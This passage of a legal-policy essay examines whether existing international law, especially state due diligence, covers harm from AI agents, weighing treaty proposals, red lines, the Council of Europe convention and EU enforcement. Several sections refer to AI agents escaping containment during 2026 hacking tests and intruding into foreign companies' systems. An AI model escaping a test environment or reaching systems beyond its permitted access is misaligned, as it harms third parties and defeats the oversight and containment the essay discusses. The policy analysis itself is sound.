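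The incidents still help to define reasonable care. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that they had different causes but one common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Anthropic accepted that real-time monitoring and a check of every route to the internet would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. A government could require companies that test models' hacking ability to do both. Both are inexpensive compared with building the models, which matters because the standard depends on what is feasible. Dias's 2025 list in Just Security is closer to this problem because it includes limits on what an agent's design enables it to do and systems for detecting failures.

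### What a state can foresee

Coco and Dias argue that a state can't excuse inaction by pointing to AI's unpredictability, because that unpredictability is well known and states are already on notice. In their example, a state that lets companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whom the software was not trained to recognise should have known that it might fail and harm people's rights.

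That argument is in tension with Dias's concession in Just Security that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms. The two are compatible only if a state needs to foresee the kind of harm, not the particular event. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, since a government that licenses a fireworks factory can foresee an explosion without knowing when it will happen.

It fits the Corfu Channel principle less well. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) notes that the Court refused to infer that a state had knowledge merely because the source of harm was on its territory. In explaining the voluntary cyber norm in 2021, a UN expert group said that a state has knowledge when it is aware of the wrongful act or another party has notified it in good faith. The group imposed no duty to monitor all activity. If general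 unpredictability were enough to establish knowledge, every state with an AI company would be treated as knowing of every failure in advance, and the word "knowingly" would mean very little.

Some lawyers want to narrow this gap by requiring states to monitor more closely. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that due diligence includes a duty to monitor for cross-border cyber harm. Oyarzábal says that the standard has always included the vigilance expected of a good government, and that states ought to know more as technology improves. A modest version of this duty seems defensible for AI. A state could require the few companies that run advanced hacking tests to report escapes, without monitoring all its networks.

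In April or May 2026, a government could say with some plausibility that it had not expected a test to spill into a foreign company's systems. After the July disclosures, that defence is very weak for any government whose companies run similar tests.

### Whether the general duties bind states

Dias writes only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. Kenny denies that any binding duty of this kind exists in cyberspace. He agrees with Coco and Dias that due diligence exists only as part of particular rules, but he rejects the idea that those rules cover all activities. He reads the Corfu Channel judgment as a decision about ships' right of passage. He also relies on the 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, in which the Court warned that the duty to prevent varies from one instrument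 to another. Because UN expert groups have called due diligence in cyberspace voluntary, he regards claims of a binding duty as proposals for new law.

The May 2024 EJIL: Talk! post *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* responds to Coco and Dias, arguing that their patchwork depends on two rules of unlimited scope. If those rules existed, a state might have to prevent a banking collapse or harmful journalism from hurting its neighbours, and the United States might have to prevent the misuse of ChatGPT. Other states could take countermeasures against any state that failed in these duties.

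Part of this objection is overstated. The Corfu Channel principle covers only acts contrary to another state's rights, which excludes much lawful but unwelcome conduct, and it requires only reasonable efforts. The objection is stronger against the no-harm principle, which also covers lawful activities. A banking collapse, for example, could easily cause significant harm abroad.

*'Cyber Due Diligence'*, an earlier article by Coco and de Souza Dias on cyber operations, objected to an "all-or-nothing" debate in which either states have agreed on a special cyber rule or they have no duty of diligence at all. It proposed the patchwork of duties as an alternative. This works for human rights and humanitarian law, where the duties have their own basis in treaties and would still apply even if Kenny were right about everything else. But it doesn't settle how far the two general principles reach,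 and the case of the escaped agent depends mainly on those.

Governments disagree too. EJIL: Talk! lists 14 states, mostly European, whose statements give some support to a binding duty in cyberspace, along with the African Union's common position. Only Costa Rica and Norway rely on cross-border harm, so the no-harm principle has especially little support. Argentina, Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States reject a binding general duty, and most states have said nothing. The American position is awkward for Dias because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, acknowledges the controversy in *Due diligence* but treats the duty as already binding on every state.

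In February 2024, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law held a roundtable of 24 experts on the question. The organisers chose them for their expertise in general international law, not for experience with technology, as Kenny explains in *The Normative Status of Sovereignty and Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*. The discussion informed a report that Kenny wrote for a project supported by the British Foreign Office. Britain has its own position to defend here, but that is no reason to dismiss the legal argument.

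In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice called due diligence a standard of conduct and confirmed a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm (Ridings 2026, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*). It placed that duty within the no-harm principle and linked it to Corfu Channel. This supports Coco and Dias's description of due diligence and makes it harder to treat Corfu Channel as a case only about ships. But the Court did not say whether a similar duty covers other kinds of harm. The opinion would be directly relevant if an AI agent caused a chemical spill that crossed a border, but applying it to a theft of data would require a further argument.

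Surya Subedi, a law professor at Leeds, reads the opinion more boldly, writing that the Court appears to have turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard (abstract reproduced in International Law Reporter's *Subedi*, 2026). That may be right for climate change, but a stricter standard in environmental law doesn't by itself extend the duty to software.

The International Law Commission has been studying due diligence since 2025 and received a first report in 2026 from Ridings, the special rapporteur who leads the work. Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to take a categorical position on the legal character of due diligence. He also warned that the International Law Association had abandoned its own study because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields of law.

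## Whether existing law is enough or AI needs a treaty

A government can have a good legal claim over harm from AI and still have no way to enforce it. Dias accepts this in her 2025 Just Security article, where she writes that geopolitical divides often paralyse the UN Security Council. The problem is worse for AI because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the United States and China can each veto Council measures against it.

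Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should prevent and reduce harm to human rights, and Dias thinks this covers the design, development and deployment of AI agents. But the principles are not law, so nobody can enforce them internationally. According to ReliefWeb, a UN working group has said that businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities" when they use someone else's AI system, but the group has no power to punish businesses that fail to meet those responsibilities.

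Victims therefore depend on national law. If an agent escapes from a test abroad and disables a freight company's booking system, the company has to sue in a national court or persuade its own government to take up the case. National laws may also conflict, and the Partnership on AI brief lists such conflicts among the gaps.

### Dias's remedies and her doubts about a treaty

Most of Dias's proposals rely on institutions that already exist. She wants the UN to appoint a Special Rapporteur on AI and Human Rights, an independent expert who would clarify how existing law applies to AI agents. The UN's new scientific panel of 40 experts and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance would encourage wider discussion of the same subject. She also wants to expand the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects the government bodies that test advanced models. Partnership on AI's *Shaping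 Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* presents her brief as a contribution to the work of the panel and the Dialogue.

At the national level, Dias asks governments and companies to provide remedies for people harmed by AI agents, make critical infrastructure more resilient, and teach the public how agents work.

These measures would reduce uncertainty more than they would improve enforcement. A special rapporteur can investigate, write to governments and publish findings, but can't order anyone to do anything. National laws can bind companies, but only if the country where a company operates is willing to pass and enforce them.

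Dias is nevertheless cautious about a treaty. In the 2024 Just Security article, she and Sagoo warn that treaties take a lot of time, political will and effort, and that technology may easily outpace them. They also fear that governments seeking consensus would weaken existing legal standards for AI. They see the generality of existing law as a strength, because a broad rule doesn't need amending whenever the technology changes.

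Some treaty systems have developed much faster than others. The UN climate convention came into force in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol followed only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. For ozone, the Montreal Protocol, which contained the detailed limits, came less than three years after the Vienna Convention. Both sets of figures come from *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* by Villalobos and Maas, who support an AI treaty. The figures suggest that the speed of a treaty depends largely on how much governments already agree, and they don't agree about much on AI.

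Dias and Sagoo want states to understand existing law better before deciding whether they need a treaty, but they don't say how much understanding would be enough. If states took as long as they have over cyberspace, the delay would amount to a decision against a treaty, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A framework convention

Villalobos and Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. They cite Coco and Dias's chapter in a footnote as an example of work that applies existing law, but don't argue against the chapter. They also warn readers not to underestimate customary law. They argue that AI also needs a single treaty system, because otherwise the United States and its allies might write one set of rules while China led a group of developing countries in writing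 another.

The two authors share Dias's worries that a framework convention tends to begin with weak obligations, that some governments treat the minimum as all they have to do, and that protocols can take decades. They propose a hybrid convention that would be vague where states disagree and specific where they already agree. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and an international body would start checking compliance immediately. States that complied could get better access to markets or to the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation system rewards its members.

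The specific part would include red lines, which are outright bans on certain systems or uses. Under a general duty such as the no-harm principle, governments can argue for years about which steps were feasible. With a red line, they would know in advance what to prohibit, and an inspector could check for violations before anyone got hurt.

Drafting a red line that lasts is harder. Villalobos and Maas give as one example a ban on developing or deploying highly advanced systems that could undertake "longer-range planning". Read literally, that might cover AI agents that companies already sell. Dias's worry about obsolescence seems justified here, although a definition left to a protocol would be easier to update.

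### A treaty with power to stop development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a narrower and stricter treaty. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, whether a company or an army built it. AI safety institutes would have access to the model's inner workings and would test it at intervals during development. Developers would have to convince the institutes that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they could not, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused.

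The conditional treaty would reverse the burden of proof. Under the rules Dias relies on, the injured state has to prove a breach, usually after something has gone wrong. The treaty would instead require the developer to make its case first, and nobody would need to show that harm had crossed a border.

States would also have ways to catch each other cheating. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for chip makers to report sales and for cloud companies to report customers who use very large amounts of computing power. Governments could look for hidden data centres with satellites and infrared imaging, or demand inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some proposed checks that would be built into chips still need research.

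The threshold at which regulation would start is a weak point. Published treaty proposals set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations that computers perform during training), a ten-thousandfold range. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so one proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest revising such thresholds every couple of months. States normally amend treaties far more slowly, so Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set and revise the number. This is sensible, but it requires governments to give a good deal of power to technical bodies.

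Tests can't prove that a model is safe, as the UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged. Agents also escaped during tests of their hacking ability in 2026, so a treaty that required more testing would need strict rules on containment. Those rules would fit naturally into the audits of developers' security that the proposed treaty includes.

This is the most politically demanding of the proposals. Its supporters say it would have to include both the United States and China, and concede that the public and policymakers may have to change how they think about risk. Existing customary law has an advantage because it binds both countries without either having to sign anything. The advantage is smaller for the general duties to prevent harm, because the United States disputes that they apply to cyberspace.

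The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the 2025 appeal that Dias discusses, is less detailed. Its supporters were particularly worried about agents that can take actions in other systems. The call would add a deadline and a set of limits that apply before harm occurs. Dias's point that existing law already governs AI doesn't really address the case for these additions, because that law has many rules on what states may do with a dangerous system but far fewer on whether anyone may build one.

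### Can old human rights carry the load?

A more direct challenge to Dias's reliance on evolutionary interpretation comes from *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025). Yuval Shany, a law professor and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, agrees that the rights to equality and privacy already apply to AI, but warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to adapt old treaties. Governments created the existing rights for other purposes, and he thinks stretching them to cover every problem with AI could overload them.

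Shany also finds that international texts on AI tend to state broad principles or give technical rules, with little in between. If an opaque system refuses someone a loan, for instance, that person may have a right to equality, but the right doesn't specify how much the bank must explain. Shany's white paper covers problems such as manipulation, biased algorithms and the lack of human contact, and proposes seven principles for a future bill of rights.

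Shany does not oppose creative interpretation, and Coco and Dias cite an article he wrote in 2013 to support their idea of functional control. He recommends starting with non-binding texts, which avoids the delays of a treaty. He also acknowledges that many human rights specialists dislike new rights because they fear "rights inflation" and don't want to admit that the law has gaps.

His evidence still poses a problem for Dias's argument. People expected human rights institutions to lead on AI, but by late 2025 he judged that they largely had not. In 2021 Coco and Dias had suggested the UN Human Rights Council as a place to clarify the law. A special rapporteur might speed up that work, but four years of limited progress is a reason to doubt that existing institutions will do it without prompting.

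### The critic who doubts both approaches

Mauricio Figueroa, a legal researcher, thinks Dias and the treaty supporters both expect too much of international law. Writing for the Society for Computers and Law in 2025, he calls the international law approach "highly superficial" because it puts the burden on states and largely overlooks the power of a few large companies. Those companies often have more resources than the countries where they operate. A company may have its data labelled in one country, test its algorithms in another and sell the product in many more.

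He thinks that ordinary national law helps keep things this way. Intellectual property law protects corporate secrets, tort law limits what companies must pay for harm, and data protection law gives rights mainly to individuals, which makes it a poor tool against mass data collection. An international duty to supervise AI companies doesn't give a government the money or expertise to do so.

This is a serious problem for due diligence. A government with few experts can reasonably do less, so it owes less, and the people who most need protection may get the least. But Figueroa's objection doesn't rule out international law. An international duty can require or encourage states to make the needed changes to their national laws on secrecy and liability. He ends by accepting that international law will be part of the solution.

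### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the closest thing to a test of Dias's worry about dilution. The Council, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Figueroa describes the convention as the first binding agreement on AI with a global focus.

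Villalobos and Maas criticise the convention's exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence, and research and development before deployment. Some of these exceptions are partial. Governments must still address the risks that companies create, but can choose measures other than the convention's own obligations. The research and development exception doesn't cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether the exception covers a test that lets an agent into a foreign company's records.

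The convention is narrower than the human rights law that Dias says already applies to AI. That law also covers harm caused by companies and what states do for national security, so the negotiators settled for less, as she feared.

The convention did not lower the existing standard, because it preserves the human rights obligations its members already have. A government could still cite one of its exceptions as evidence that the law requires nothing more. Britain made a similar argument when UN experts described due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. Villalobos and Maas call the convention's obligations "mostly redundant" with established rules, and Figueroa finds no innovative mechanisms in its 36 articles. If they are right, the convention supports Dias's complaint about the effort treaties take more than her complaint that they dilute existing law.

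The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it. In July 2026 a Latin American and Caribbean position paper from Globethics (2026) was still urging governments to promote ratification. Countries outside the original group can join only if all existing parties agree. India has stayed out of the Council's earlier cybercrime convention partly because it had no role in negotiating it, and many countries could stay out of the AI convention for the same reason.

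### Where the positions are compatible

Coco and Dias support one restriction that treaty campaigners want. In their handbook chapter, they suggest that states consider a moratorium on developing, acquiring, selling and deploying fully automated weapons, especially those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The moratorium would last at least until research had made such systems predictable and transparent enough. This is very close to a red line, since it would stop a weapon before it had harmed anyone, but they present it as something a careful state might do rather than a ban that binds every state.

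At the end of their chapter, Coco and Dias expect diligent states to cooperate, agree on specific measures against AI threats, and seek consensus at the UN on how much human control autonomous weapons require. States should also work together to prevent an AI arms race and share the results of their legal reviews. On this view, negotiating new rules can be a way to fulfil an existing duty. Coco and Dias prefer to hold such negotiations in existing UN bodies rather than in a new one for AI.

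Other groups have also combined the positions. Global Partners Digital (2026) asked governments to commit to AI red lines "as part of their human rights obligations", and planned a brief on how to enforce them under existing law. The Globethics paper recommends binding treaties, red lines and a UN special rapporteur. Even the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would give the main role to AI safety institutes, whose network Dias wants to expand. The treaty would give the institutes the power to trigger a pause, whereas Dias would use them for research.

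### Where governments stand in late 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the dates announced in IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). According to an automatic UN transcript, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office opened a session on human rights on the second day. The Dialogue comes closest to what Dias recommended, because its remit takes existing international law as given. But it is a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, so it can neither enforce existing rules nor make binding new ones.

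On 30 November, a month before the Global Call's deadline of 31 December, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would set new principles, but Britain has not said that they would be legally binding. A duty to disclose incidents would be useful even under existing law, because it would help establish what a state knew.

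Governments have gone furthest towards new international rules for AI in the area of weapons. On 21 November, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Humanitarian law continues to apply in the meantime, so states are adding to existing law rather than replacing it.

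Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month. The investigations would apply a law that is already in force, but the EU wrote that law specifically for AI, and it binds companies directly.

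This could lend some support to Dias's argument, since she expects domestic legal systems to do much of the enforcing. Her critics could answer that the EU needed a new law before it could act. Like the Council of Europe's convention, that law may also have a gap for research. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority.
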